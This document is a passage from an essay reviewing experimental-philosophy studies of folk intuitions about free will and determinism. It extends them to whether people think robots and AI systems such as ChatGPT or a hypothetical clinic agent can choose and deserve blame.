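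| Story | Agreement with bypassing (1 to 7) | Deny that such things happen there |
|---|---|---|
| Making a decision | 4.75 | 47% |
| Adding numbers | 3.50 | 12% |
| A tree falling | 2.00 | 0% |

Nearly half of participants said that people in a deterministic universe don't make decisions, even though the story had just described John making one. These participants were also the most likely to say that decisions have no effect there. Rose and Nichols conclude that many people think a decision has to be undetermined. People who think this will naturally say that decisions have no effect in a deterministic universe, because they believe there are none.

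This fits poorly with Monroe and Malle's view that the folk concept of choice is purely psychological, because believing, wanting and intending don't obviously require a gap in the chain of causes. But 53 per cent agreed that people make decisions in that universe. Rose and Nichols also kept only the 95 of 158 participants who correctly answered two simple questions about the story, and it isn't clear how the other 63 understood it.

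Rose and Nichols's account also allows another interpretation of Murray and Nahmias's direct test. Telling readers that decisions have effects in a deterministic universe implies that decisions exist there, which may lead readers who doubted this to think that free will exists there too.

### Varying determinism and control separately

Shepherd (2017), in *The Folk Psychological Roots of Free Will*, took the more promising approach of varying the details independently. His 456 participants read about Mr Q, who struggles not to shout obscenities when he is angry. One day his boss provokes him, and Mr Q will lose his job if he swears. Versions of the story differed in whether Mr Q's universe was determined, whether his impulse control worked (he stays quiet) or failed (he swears), and whether the mechanism of control was conscious. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether he acted of his own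 free will.

| Mr Q's impulse control | Undetermined universe | Determined universe |
|---|---|---|
| Works, conscious | 5.51 | 4.61 |
| Works, non-conscious | 4.63 | 3.49 |
| Fails, conscious | 4.76 | 3.50 |
| Fails, non-conscious | 4.45 | 2.88 |

On average, determinism lowers the rating by about 1.2 points, and failing control and non-conscious control each lower it by about 0.7. The effects add up without any clear interaction. Shepherd counts this against the bypassing account. On that account, if the story makes clear that a conscious process kept Mr Q quiet, readers should see that his mind played a part, and determinism should stop mattering. But determinism still lowers his rating by 0.9 points in that case.

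But the top row also gives compatibilists some support. The determined Mr Q who consciously controls himself scores 4.61, which is still on the free side of the midpoint and about the same as the score for an undetermined Mr Q whose control is non-conscious. Determinism made people less confident that a Mr Q with conscious control was free, but on average they didn't deny it.

Participants' explanations are consistent with Shepherd's reading. In the determined versions, 65 to 84 per cent cited the kind of universe Mr Q lives in as a reason for their answer, compared with 38 to 48 per cent in the undetermined versions.

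The comparison between working and failing control is flawed because Mr Q behaves well in one and badly in the other, so people may have been reacting to the swearing. The comparison between the two universes doesn't have this problem. However, Shepherd asked about free will, not blame, and judgments about the two can differ, as in Turri's dog owner case.

### Reading chance into a determined world

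Bypassing would explain away incompatibilist answers, but compatibilist answers may also rest on a mistake. Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* that people tacitly read chance into deterministic stories. A reader who says that Jeremy robbed the bank freely may be imagining that he could still have done something the computer hadn't predicted. If so, her answer doesn't tell us whether she thinks freedom is compatible with determinism.

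Researchers analysed answers from 1,296 Americans who read either a story about a supercomputer that predicts what an agent will do or a story about a universe that somebody keeps recreating. Participants set a slider from 0 to 100 to show how likely it was that the agent would do something other than what the computer predicted (or, in the second story, than what happens each time). The correct answer is 0. In stories about a particular act, half of the participants chose a higher number.

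Across the stories about a particular act, some versions of which featured a robot, 52 per cent of people who left room for chance also affirmed free will, compared with 27 per cent of those who didn't. In the versions with human agents, 39 per cent of people who put the chance at zero said that the agent was free, far below the 76 per cent who said so about Jeremy in 2005.

Compatibilists can object that participants may have used the slider to say that Jeremy would have acted differently if his situation had been different. Nadelhoffer and colleagues grant that some participants probably read the questions this way, but find it implausible that most did, since in that sense there is nearly always a chance that things could have gone differently. They seem to be right, but a participant who sets the slider at 3 may simply doubt that a computer could be so good. Of those who read the supercomputer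 story about a particular act, 77 per cent thought this was impossible.

A bigger problem with the figure of 39 per cent is that excluding participants by their answers about chance may remove too many compatibilists. According to Nadelhoffer and colleagues' mediation analysis, the judgment about free will influences the answer about chance, and not the other way round. Suppose a participant thinks that Jeremy is free because he acted on his own wishes, and therefore moves the slider up to 5. Discarding all answers above zero would remove hers, but keep most of those from people who denied free will from the start. The remaining participants would then look more incompatibilist than the population they came from. The experiment shows that many apparently compatibilist answers are unreliable, but we can't use it to estimate how many compatibilists there are.

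*An error theory for compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Millan, 2015) raises a further worry about compatibilist answers, which is that some participants may attribute free will to everyone, whatever the story says. Across five studies, people generally distinguished determinism from fate, yet a large share still called a person free and responsible when fate had settled what he would do regardless of earlier events. Other experiments suggest that the story does make some difference, because people's answers about fated agents depend on whether fate works through the agents' thoughts or bypasses them.

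### Conflicting intuitions, or no concept at all

*Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, by Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis, cites about as many papers in favour of natural compatibilism as against it. In May 2025, Joshua Knobe and Sam Murray debated how to interpret this split on the Experimental Philosophy Blog.

Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism*, argues that researchers should stop treating strange answers as a sign of flawed study materials. Rewriting the scenario to eliminate these answers would be like rewording an opinion poll to eliminate opinions that the pollster thinks are false. People say that actions in a deterministic universe don't depend on beliefs and values, and that someone there could crave ice cream and give in but couldn't crave it and resist. On his reading, they mean what they say and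 hold an extreme incompatibilism, on which determinism destroys ordinary human agency as well as moral responsibility.

Murray replied that the answers are inconsistent as well as extreme. In one of his studies with Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, a fair number of participants agreed to all three of the following claims about the same person:

- It makes no sense to say that he made his own choice.
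- He will perform the action no matter what.
- There was at least a slight chance that he could have chosen not to, even with the same past and the same laws of nature.

The third claim contradicts determinism and is hard to reconcile with the second. Murray thinks the participants don't understand determinism, because nobody has the concept unless they have taken a philosophy class. Asking for the folk concept of determinism would be like asking for the folk concept of nuclear fission. If Murray is right, ordinary people are neither compatibilists nor incompatibilists.

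Knobe answered that people may have both intuitions, as philosophers do, but not be bothered by the conflict. Murray conceded that inconsistent answers don't prove a concept is missing, since people can contradict themselves about things they do understand. Neither could name evidence that would settle the matter.

Predicting blame may not require settling the disagreement between the two accounts. On both, people have no stable theory of determinism that they consult when they judge a particular person. Their answer depends on whether the wording of a story brings to mind a future without alternatives or a mind that has no effect on what happens.

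### General beliefs and particular agents

Other researchers tried to weaken people's belief in free will to see whether their moral judgments would soften. Early results suggested that people whose belief had been challenged were more permissive, attributed less responsibility and favoured milder punishment. A large project to repeat well-known psychology experiments later failed to reproduce one of the founding results, which Vohs and Schooler had published in 2008.

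Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) ran four experiments on this question in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*. In the first, working through a series of statements designed to undermine belief in free will did not change how much participants blamed wrongdoers or wanted to punish them. The second experiment tried six different threats to free will, and none changed judgments of blame or wrongness.

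In the third experiment, challenging people's general belief in free will again made no difference to blame, but changing the wrongdoer's apparent choice capacity had a strong effect. Choice capacity here means the ability to consider options, form an intention and act on it without being controlled by someone else. In the fourth experiment, blame also changed with how free the agent in a story seemed, and a mediation analysis indicated that perceived choice capacity explained the change.

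A few minutes of reading may barely weaken a lifelong belief, so these null results can't show that someone who really gave up on free will would go on blaming others as before. The mediation analysis in the fourth experiment also doesn't establish which judgment came first, but the third experiment avoids that problem by changing choice capacity directly.

The result also fits Nichols and Knobe's finding that people can reject responsibility in the abstract and still condemn Bill. But a determinism cue is closer to the information about the wrongdoer than to the general threat. "It was trained to delete the folder" describes one agent and one act, and a listener could easily take it to mean that this agent was incapable of choosing.

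### Is the act fixed, or is the thinking idle?

A cue that an act was determined could lower blame in two ways. People might think the act was bound to happen and that nobody deserves blame for such an act. Or they might think the agent's own thinking had no effect on the act, so it wasn't really the agent's doing.

Researchers could separate the effect of determinism from the effect of whether an agent's thoughts influence what she does by varying each independently. Suppose a human clerk at a clinic deletes a folder of patient records. Half of the participants read that, given everything that had happened before, she had to delete it. The other half read that she could have done otherwise with the same past. Within each half, some read that she would have kept the folder if she had thought the records mattered, and the rest read that she would have deleted it whatever she thought. Both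 additions are consistent with determinism.

| Story about the clerk | Blame if people care whether the act was fixed | Blame if people care whether her thinking was idle |
|---|---|---|
| Act not fixed, thinking makes a difference | High | High |
| Act fixed, thinking makes a difference | Low | High |
| Act not fixed, thinking idle | High | Low |
| Act fixed, thinking idle | Low | Low |

The second row matters most because the clerk's act is determined but still results from her own reasoning. The closest existing case, Shepherd's Mr Q, suggests that both details affect judgments, at least about free will. Monroe, Brady and Malle's results give some reason to expect blame to depend more on the clerk's thinking. If it does, adding a sentence that says her reasoning made a difference should restore most of the blame that the words "had to" removed.

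Rose and Nichols's findings would complicate the test. If nearly half of readers think that a person whose actions are determined doesn't make decisions, many will find the second story contradictory, and some will resolve this by imagining that the act wasn't fixed. The researchers would need to ask every participant whether the clerk made a decision and whether she might have acted differently given the same past. They should report these answers alongside the blame ratings but not use them to exclude participants, because wanting to blame the clerk could influence how people answer.

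People in Knobe's experiments thought that in a deterministic universe a computer's programs and data would still affect what it does, but that a person's beliefs and decisions would not affect what the person does. A cue that makes people think a clerk's reasoning has no effect on the clerk's actions may therefore not lead them to the same conclusion about a computer.

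## When people say that a machine can choose

Calling a machine's behaviour determined can only make people think it is less free if they already thought it had some freedom. Rose and Nichols supposed that people don't expect computers to have free will, which is plausible for ordinary desktop computers. But researchers have also asked about cyborgs, humanoid robots, vacuum cleaners and chatbots, and the answers vary a lot. In the studies of free will or choice, adults judged imaginary characters or a humanoid robot, and children judged humanoid robots or household gadgets from before ChatGPT. The largest survey covered real products, including ChatGPT and a program somewhat like the clinic's file-keeping agent, but it asked about planning, feeling and responsibility, not choice.

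### Choice without a soul

Some scholars think that ordinary people locate free will in the soul. If so, people should deny free will to anything without a soul, however it behaves. Monroe, Dillon and Malle tested this in 2014, in the experiments with human and robotic characters mentioned earlier. According to Brown University, where Malle was a professor, 197 online volunteers each read about one of five characters:

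- a normal human
- an "akratic" human, who can't use his thoughts to control his actions
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

The volunteers read about seven offences their character had committed, some worse than others, and rated how much blame it deserved for each. Then they answered questions about whether the character could do things such as choose and form intentions, and whether it had a soul.

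Volunteers generally thought that both the normal human and the akratic human had souls, but that only the normal one had free will. Most were sure that the cyborg had free will but doubted that it had a soul. Blame followed these judgments about free will. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the normal human and the cyborg received the most blame, followed by the AI in a human body, the akratic human and the robot. Even the robot's blame was close to the middle of the scale, so people didn't excuse it completely.

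A second experiment, with 124 new volunteers, used four characters chosen to separate having a soul from being able to choose.

| Character | Soul | Able to choose | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal human | Yes | Yes | Human |
| Akratic human | Yes | No | Human |
| Cyborg | No | Yes | Human |
| Robot | No | No | Artificial |

Sixty-eight per cent of these volunteers said they believed in souls, but the belief hardly affected their verdicts. According to Monroe's own summary for In-Mind, how much choice people saw in a character accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in their free will ratings and 52 per cent of the variation in blame. Having a soul, or being an "uncaused cause", accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in free will ratings and none of the variation in blame. For comparison, SAT scores account for about 30 per cent of the variation in American students' first-year college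 grades.

The best predictors of both free will and blame were the ability to choose intentionally and freedom from other people's control. The second is hard to apply to a trained system. Nobody is controlling the clinic's agent when it deletes the folder, but a company shaped everything it tends to do, and we can't tell from the experiments whether people would count that as control by others. Children do seem to notice when somebody is controlling a machine at the time. *The minds of machines* (Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir, 2023) describes a study by Chernyak and Gary in which five- and seven-year-olds credited a robot dog with more feelings when it moved by itself than when someone moved it by remote control.

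The order of questions in the first experiment is one problem with concluding that choice is all that matters. Volunteers assigned blame before they answered the questions about choice, and someone who has just blamed a cyborg for seven offences may feel obliged to say that it could choose. Monroe and colleagues addressed this in 2016 by changing the wrongdoer's capacity for choice directly, and found that blame changed too.

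The other problem is that both of the characters who can choose have human brains, and the only character with an artificial brain can't choose, as the last column of the table shows. The akratic human shows that people don't consider a human brain enough for free will, but they might still consider it necessary. To find out, we need a machine that has an artificial brain and can choose.

### Two machines that behave alike

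In Shepherd's (2014) *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, 179 online participants recruited in the United States imagined a future with humanoid machines that have computers for brains. The machines look, talk and act so much like people that it takes something like an X-ray to tell them apart.

In half of the stories, the machines are conscious and can feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do. In the other stories, the machines do none of this, even when they say "Ouch!" A machine named Sal then sees a man leave his wallet on a table in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it.

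On a scale from 1 to 6, agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 when he was conscious and 2.97 when he wasn't, a very large difference (Cohen's d of about 1.4). (Shepherd describes 1 as strong agreement, but his results only make sense if higher numbers mean more agreement.) It made no difference whether Sal returned the wallet or stole it. Ratings of control, blame, moral responsibility and whether Sal "decided" followed much the same pattern.

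People will say that a machine with a computer in its head instead of a human brain acted freely, provided they accept that it is conscious. This result is also a problem for the idea that reasons-responsiveness is enough for control. If the unconscious Sal behaves exactly as a person would, he also responds to reasons as a person would. He'd presumably leave the wallet alone if he saw a policeman. Yet participants still tended to deny that he was free.

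It's less clear what "conscious" contributed. The description combines feelings and colours with conscious deliberation, and deliberation is already part of choice capacity. A reader who learns that Sal doesn't "consciously deliberate" could easily conclude that he doesn't deliberate at all, in which case Shepherd's result may simply repeat Monroe, Dillon and Malle's. Later work by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suggests that feelings matter too.

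Shepherd's other experiments, about a human called Jim, give some reason to think that conscious control matters in its own right. Jim can't consciously control his left hand, which sometimes unbuttons his shirt while his right hand buttons it. In a bar, he punches a man named Larry with one hand or the other. Some of the 144 participants read that Jim loves fighting, and the rest read that he is a committed pacifist.

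| | Punches with the hand he controls | Punches with the hand he can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Jim loves fighting | 5.80 | 2.91 |
| Jim is a pacifist | 5.37 | 2.14 |

Conscious control raised the free will ratings by about 3 points on the 6-point scale. Whether the punch fitted Jim's character changed them by less than 1 point. Training gives an AI system stable tendencies that are a little like a character. Jim's case suggests that, without conscious control, fitting those tendencies would do little to make people treat an act as the system's own. But participants may have thought that the left hand wasn't really part of Jim, so that he hadn't punched anybody, and it's hard to know what the equivalent would be for software.

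An unconscious machine is also harder to imagine than Shepherd's wording suggests. Of the 94 participants who read about the unconscious Sal, 68 agreed at least slightly that such a machine made sense. The others might have pictured a Sal who secretly had some feelings, or one who behaved more stiffly than described. In another experiment, participants read about Jim, who has no conscious vision on his right side and punches Larry, who is standing there. Forty of the 99 people who read this version said that Jim was aware of punching him. People seem to imagine consciousness as part of purposeful behaviour, even when they are told it is absent.

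### Agency and experience

Nobody can say for certain whether a real AI system is conscious, so people have to form their own impression, a process psychologists call mind perception. The standard starting point is a survey published by Gray and colleagues in 2007. They showed people 13 entities, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about abilities such as feeling fear. The answers varied along two main dimensions. Agency covers abilities such as planning and self-control, while experience covers feelings such as fear and pain. The robot scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child on agency, and about level with a dead person on experience. Other researchers have proposed one, three or five dimensions.

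Ladak and colleagues repeated the exercise with real products. Their preregistered survey covered 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, from a plate to an adult human. The final sample was 975 people in the United States, representative by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person saw a random half of the entities, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals" and how far it can "exercise self-control". These two ratings measured agency, and two more, about pleasure and pain, measured experience. For what the researchers call moral agency, participants rated how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome.

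| | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4 | Jennie, a robot puppy, 22 | Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, 39 | 94 |
| Experience | Plate, 4 | Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, 5 | Jennie, 17 | 97 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9 | Roomba, 23 | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car, 55 | 94 |

Respondents' ratings of ChatGPT's capacity for experience were not reliably different from their ratings of a rock's. They rated its agency slightly below that of AgentGPT, a program that splits a goal into smaller tasks and carries them out by itself. AgentGPT is the closest thing in the survey to the clinic's agent, and respondents rated its agency about the same as a chicken's.

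Together with Shepherd's result, these numbers suggest that most people would deny that ChatGPT has free will. Sal seemed free to people only if he could feel, and people think ChatGPT feels about as much as a rock does. But this inference combines two different groups' answers to different questions. The survey included no question about whether any of the systems can choose.

Agency ratings aren't a good substitute for asking people whether a machine can choose. People rated a toddler's agency so low that it wasn't reliably different from Cicero's, presumably because toddlers are bad at planning and self-control, but toddlers do make choices. People may also think that a chess program is very good at planning and still doubt that it chooses anything. And because the agency score averages the questions about planning and self-control, we can't tell from it which of the two people were denying.

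The systems rated highest on agency were not the ones rated most responsible. Cicero ranked first on agency but fairly low on moral agency, while the Tesla scored about as high on moral agency as a chimpanzee, perhaps because people were thinking about what a car can do to a pedestrian. Across the 14 AI systems, higher ratings of agency and of experience both went with higher ratings of moral agency, but this correlation does not establish whether perceiving a mind causes people to blame it.

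The averages may also understate what some users think. In a nationally representative American survey by Anthis and colleagues, which Ladak and colleagues cite, 10 per cent of people believed that ChatGPT is sentient. That is a small minority, but ChatGPT has a very large number of users. In a study by Jacobs and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT's agency and experience higher after seeing its answers to three short prompts. Two sentences and a picture may not convey what it is like to use such a system. Ladak and colleagues published their results in spring 2025, and people who have since handed whole tasks to AI agents might well give higher ratings for planning.

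### "Chose to" or "had to"?

A more direct approach is to show people a machine doing something and ask whether it chose to. Researchers have done this mostly with children, who are less likely than adults to already have an opinion about what computers are.

Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, in *Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?*, began in 2019 with 32 children aged five to seven. Half watched videos of Robovie, a toy robot about 35 centimetres tall, and half watched a boy called Billy. The researchers wanted both characters to have a fixed habit of playing science games. Robovie was "programmed" to know about science and play science games. The paper describes Billy as "born" to play them, although the children heard only that his parents are scientists, so he knows a lot about science. They also heard several times that Robovie or Billy only plays the science game.

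Each child then saw three situations with a science game and a history game in the room. In the first, nothing prevented playing the science game. In the second, playing it would hurt the feelings of someone who was joining in. In the third, it was broken. The child predicted which game Robovie or Billy would play, and then said whether he "chose to" or "had to" play it.

| Situation | Prediction for Billy | Prediction for Robovie | "Chose to" or "had to" |
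|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | Science game | Science game | Split for both |
| Science game would hurt someone | History game | Split | Split for both |
| Science game is broken | History game | History game | Mostly "had to" for both |

Robovie and Billy differ in only one row. The children expected Billy to change games to spare someone's feelings, but were divided about whether Robovie would. They gave much the same answers for both about whether he chose to do what he did. Flanagan and colleagues conclude that the children thought the robot was more constrained when morality was involved, but the difference is in what the children expected Robovie to do. A robot that carries on with the science game while another child cries might have no choice, or it might not care, and the researchers mention the second possibility.

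The similar answers about choice are weak evidence that children see robots and people alike. Each group had 16 children, and even if 12 in a group said "chose to", the result would not differ reliably from chance. In the situation where someone might get hurt, the children were also answering about different acts, since some had just predicted the science game and others the history game.

A more basic flaw is that the question treats "chose to" and "had to" as opposites. Most of the adults Shepard and O'Grady tested said that Stephanie made a choice about the camping trip even when only one option was really open to her. A child who thinks Robovie made a choice but couldn't have done anything else has no correct answer to give. The even split might come from children who disagree about robots or from children guessing between two answers that both seem right.

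*Constrained Choice* (2021), by the same three researchers, also tested adults. When nothing moral was involved, children again saw about as much free choice in the robot as in the boy, whereas adults saw more in the boy. When someone might get hurt, both age groups considered the robot more constrained than the boy.

*Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will* (Flanagan and Kushnir, 2022) reports that adults did not expect the robot to change games to avoid upsetting someone. Unlike the children, they did not expect it to change even when the science game was broken. Adults apparently took "programmed to play science games" to mean that the robot would stick to one routine whatever happened. That is a reasonable guess about a wind-up toy but a poor description of a trained policy, because a note on a folder can be enough to change what a trained agent does.

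### The vacuum cleaner and the toe

Flanagan and colleagues asked 127 children aged four to eleven about two familiar machines, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, as well as Nao, a humanoid research robot. The researchers included the familiar machines because few children have a humanoid robot at home, and they might be too ready to say that such a robot can choose because it has a face. Most of the children took part in a museum or laboratory, and 8 per cent over Zoom in April 2020, so the Alexa they had in mind was much simpler than current chatbots.

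The children heard stories about harmless and harmful actions. In the harmless story about Roomba, someone programmed it to clean only the bedroom, and today it is cleaning the bedroom. In the harmful stories, Roomba hurts someone's toe while cleaning the floor, Alexa says something that makes someone cry, and Nao does both kinds of harm. For each action, the children said whether the machine did it on purpose or by accident, and whether it had to do it or could have chosen not to.

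| What happens | Machine | Did it on purpose | Could have chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| It does what someone programmed it to do | Nao | 69% | 54% |
| | Alexa | 68% | 58% |
| | Roomba | 72% | 57% |
| It hurts someone's toe | Nao | 7% | 82% |
| | Roomba | 3% | 74% |
| It makes someone cry | Nao | 19% | 84% |
| | Alexa | 24% | 79% |

More than half of the children said a vacuum cleaner could go against its programming. Three quarters said the vacuum could have chosen not to run into somebody's toe, although nearly all of them thought the collision was an accident. These two answers can fit together, as when we say that a careless driver hit a gatepost by accident but could have avoided it.

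Children saw more choice when the machine did harm, perhaps because they wanted it to have had an alternative, or because they thought that anything that can choose would choose not to hurt people. But the stories also differed in another way. In the harmless stories, the children heard that someone had programmed the machine to do this one thing, whereas in the harmful stories it was doing its ordinary work when something went wrong. This made the programming more prominent in the harmless stories, which alone could have lowered the number of children who saw a choice.

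With each extra year of age, the odds that a child said the machine could choose fell by 37 per cent for the harmless action, 26 per cent for the hurt toe and 37 per cent for the tears. If three in four children of one age said that Alexa could choose, a 37 per cent drop in the odds would mean that a little under two in three children a year older said so. Only children younger than ten were reliably more likely than chance to say that a machine could have chosen not to do harm. One seven-year-old shared the older children's view, saying of Roomba that "basically it has to move no matter what".

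As children grow up, they come to see less freedom in machines but more in people. Flanagan and Kushnir point out that four-year-olds tend to think people can't act against their own desires, while older children increasingly think they can. So children aren't becoming more sceptical about choice in general.

There is little evidence that what children learn about programming explains this. A child's exposure to such technology made no significant difference to the answers. The 16 children who were given a definition of "programmed" (roughly, that someone made the machine do something) were more likely to say that the machines could go against their programming, at 81 per cent compared with 49 per cent of the others. But 16 is a small number, and those children had asked for help or looked confused, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with. Still, a child who hears that somebody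 made Roomba clean the bedroom may well think of a parent making her clean hers, and she knows from experience that being made to do something leaves other possibilities.

The children show some of the adult pattern too. Those who credited a machine with more of a mind, such as the ability to think and know good from bad, were more likely to say that it could have chosen not to do harm, even after the researchers controlled for age. The correlations are modest, between 0.20 and 0.29. Part of the correlation for Nao is automatic, because its mind score includes a question about choosing to move, but the correlation also appears for Roomba, whose score leaves that question out.

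Today's children also may not grow up to share the opinions of today's adults. The study compared children of different ages at one time and didn't follow them as they grew. Flanagan and Kushnir suggest that people who grow up talking to machines might keep thinking of them as free in some sense.

### Do people mean it literally?

People say that a car decided not to start without believing that it made a decision. Someone who says that the clinic's agent chose to delete the folder might be speaking in the same way. She might instead be making the true but undemanding claim that the agent had two options and its software selected one, as a chess program selects a move. Or she might mean that the agent thought about it and made up its mind, as a human clerk would. Someone who rates "the agent chose" 5 out of 7 could mean any of these.

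The children's answers about purpose are good evidence that a phrase can change its meaning when people apply it to a machine. Older children were more likely than younger ones to say that a machine carried out its harmless programmed action on purpose, but less likely to say that it could have chosen otherwise. This combination would be strange if "on purpose" meant what it does for people, but it makes sense if the older children meant "by design", as when we say that a tap drips on purpose to stop the pipes from freezing. Flanagan and colleagues suggest this interpretation.

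People can give the same answer for different reasons, and researchers who record only the answers will miss the difference. Two ten-year-olds in that study said that it isn't okay to yell at a machine. One explained that "the microphone sensors might break if you yell too loudly", and the other said that the robot would "actually feel really sad".

Adults also talk about robots much as they talk about people. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (2022) reviews earlier work in which people made similar judgments about how intentional and controllable an action was, whether a human or a robot performed it. In another study it cites, people still attributed a robot's behaviour to its thinking after learning how it made decisions. This shows how useful such language is for explaining what a robot does, but people would also use it to explain a chess program's moves if they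 had no better way to predict them.

Shepherd's case of unconscious Sal is a better test because it separates the demanding sense of "decided" from the undemanding one. Sal notices the wallet, walks over and takes it, just as someone who had weighed the risk would. In the sense in which a chess program decides, he plainly decided to steal it. Participants on the whole didn't agree, and they seem to have taken "decided" to require more than selecting an action, at least when it appeared in a list with free will, blame and moral responsibility. They might have been more willing to say that Sal decided in casual conversation.

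Yet people don't always think a decision requires awareness, even when they judge a human. Of the 59 participants who accepted that Jim was unaware of punching the man on his blind side, 21 said that he decided to do it. But they may have said this because Jim normally makes conscious decisions.

Evidence is mixed on whether talk of machine choice becomes rarer when people stop to think, as it should if it were only a slip of the tongue. Flanagan and Kushnir cite research in which adults were more willing to treat robots as human-like when they had to answer quickly, which suggests a reflex that reflection corrects. But *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning* (2024) describes several studies in which people seemed reluctant at first to attribute human qualities to machines and became more willing after deeper consideration. Both findings could be right if hurried people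 react to how a robot moves or talks, while people with more time think about what abilities it would need to behave that way. In that case, what people say about a machine's choices should depend heavily on what they have been told about how it works.

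## What changes when a machine is called programmed, trained or deterministic

In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2019) described two kinds of robot to students at Georgia State University. One had learned French by talking to French people, and the other left the factory speaking every language. The difference had no detectable effect on any of the students' judgments. The robot that learned French seems more like a person, so students might have seen more free will in it if people judge a machine's choices by what they know about how it works.

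### Robots that learn and robots that don't

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall ran two studies, both before ChatGPT existed. In the first, students imagined a future with humanoid robots that have sophisticated computers instead of brains but look, talk and act just like people, as in Shepherd's story about Sal. One group read that the robots can "learn from their interactions so that they can change over time", for example by learning a language from people who speak it. Another group read that the robots came "pre-programmed" with everything they needed to know to act suitably in any situation, including how to speak any language.

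Both groups then read about five robots in everyday scenes. For example, Taylor yells and guards a hand after a car door slams on it, Kelly frees a dog's paw from a sewer grate, and Ryan stands in a supermarket aisle holding two boxes of cereal before putting one back. A third group read the same scenes with humans instead of robots.

The students rated eight statements about free will from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers combined the ratings into one score. Four of the statements were that the robots have free will, can make choices, are able to do otherwise and control their actions. The other four were that the robots act of their own free will when they do something good, that they do so when they do something bad, that they and not their programmers are in control, and that what they do is up to them.

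The researchers analysed answers from 324 students, of whom 211 had read about robots and the rest about humans. The students rated the robots' free will near the middle of the scale, about 1.5 standard deviations below the humans'. The learning robots scored no higher than the preprogrammed ones on free will or any other measure.

The second study, with 278 students in the final sample, kept the two descriptions of the robots' origins but replaced the scenes with a statement about whether the robots are conscious. Again, learning made no detectable difference.

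Nahmias, Allen and Loveall call this surprising and offer two explanations. The students may have thought that learning mattered less than the other things they read about the robots. Or they may have already assumed that robots are fully preprogrammed, and a few sentences weren't enough to change that assumption.

Researchers could help tell these two explanations apart by asking the students who read about learning whether the robots can do only what somebody programmed them to do. If most say yes, they didn't absorb the description. If most say no but still don't attribute more free will to the learning robots, they understood the description but didn't think learning mattered to free will.

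A third possibility is that learning has a small effect and the studies missed it. The chapter doesn't give average scores for the two kinds of robot, so we can't see how close they were. If learning raises free will scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and half of the students who read about robots in each study read about learning ones, two studies of this size would both miss the effect about four times in ten.

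The wording also drew only a weak contrast between the preprogrammed robots and the learning robots. The preprogrammed robots' program lets them "behave appropriately across different situations", so they are just as flexible as the learning robots. The story's only example of learning is about languages, so a student could accept that a robot learned Spanish and still assume that somebody programmed its goals.

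Neither group read that anyone had *trained* the robots, either. A robot that learns from its interactions seems to do the learning itself, whereas training is something that someone else does to it. "Trained" could therefore raise free will ratings by suggesting that the robot has a developing mind, and lower them by suggesting that a company shaped it. If the two inferences are about equally strong, a study that measures only their combined effect will show no effect.

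The free will scale could hide an effect in the same way, because it averages ratings of "can make choices" with ratings of the ability to do otherwise. Shepard and O'Grady's participants treated making a choice quite differently from having a choice.

The students were about 20 years old on average, more than two thirds were women, and all attended one university. Few can have used a system like today's AI agents, and their idea of a robot may have come mostly from films. People who now regularly hear about companies training new models may find it easier to imagine a machine whose behaviour nobody explicitly programmed.

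### Robots that feel

In the second study, some students read that the robots "actually feel pain, see colors, and experience emotions". Others read that the robots do everything people do in just the same ways, but only appear to have these experiences. Calling the robots conscious did raise their free will score, by about 0.3 points on the 7-point scale, which was barely statistically significant. It made no detectable difference to how morally responsible the robots seemed, or to how well students thought the robots could reason and reflect.

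This effect is much smaller than the 2-point difference Shepherd found with Sal, perhaps because the unconscious Sal also lacked conscious deliberation. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall did not mention deliberation, and their students thought the unconscious robots could reason about as well as the conscious ones. Shepherd also asked about one robot's theft or good deed, whereas these students judged robots in general.

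Nahmias, Allen and Loveall then used mediation analysis to ask which part of consciousness mattered. They distinguished between sensations (such as smelling food), basic emotions (such as fear) and what they call Strawsonian emotions (such as guilt, pride and caring about others). These are named after the philosopher Peter Strawson, who tied responsibility to feelings like resentment and gratitude. Multiplying the first two columns of numbers below gives each category's estimated contribution to the 0.3-point rise.

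| What students thought the robots could feel | Rise when the robots are called conscious | Extra free will per point | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawsonian emotions | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| Basic emotions | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Sensations | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The description most strongly increased students' belief that the robots have sensations, but students who believed this were hardly more likely to believe that the robots have free will. Nearly all of the description's effect on belief in free will is explained by students' belief that the robots have emotions. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suggest that people think a free agent must be able to care about its choices and how they turn out.

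The researchers varied consciousness but not emotion, so the mediation could run in the other direction. Students who already thought the robots were free may have credited them with guilt as a result. Still, if the suggestion is right, it also explains why learning made no difference, since a robot can learn a language without caring about anything.

### Same inputs, same behaviour

Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, varied whether a machine was deterministic instead of varying its origin. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk imagined a very sophisticated humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being. In one version, the mechanisms that control its behaviour "operate deterministically", so it would do exactly the same thing each time it received exactly the same inputs. In the other version, the same inputs could lead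 to different behaviour.

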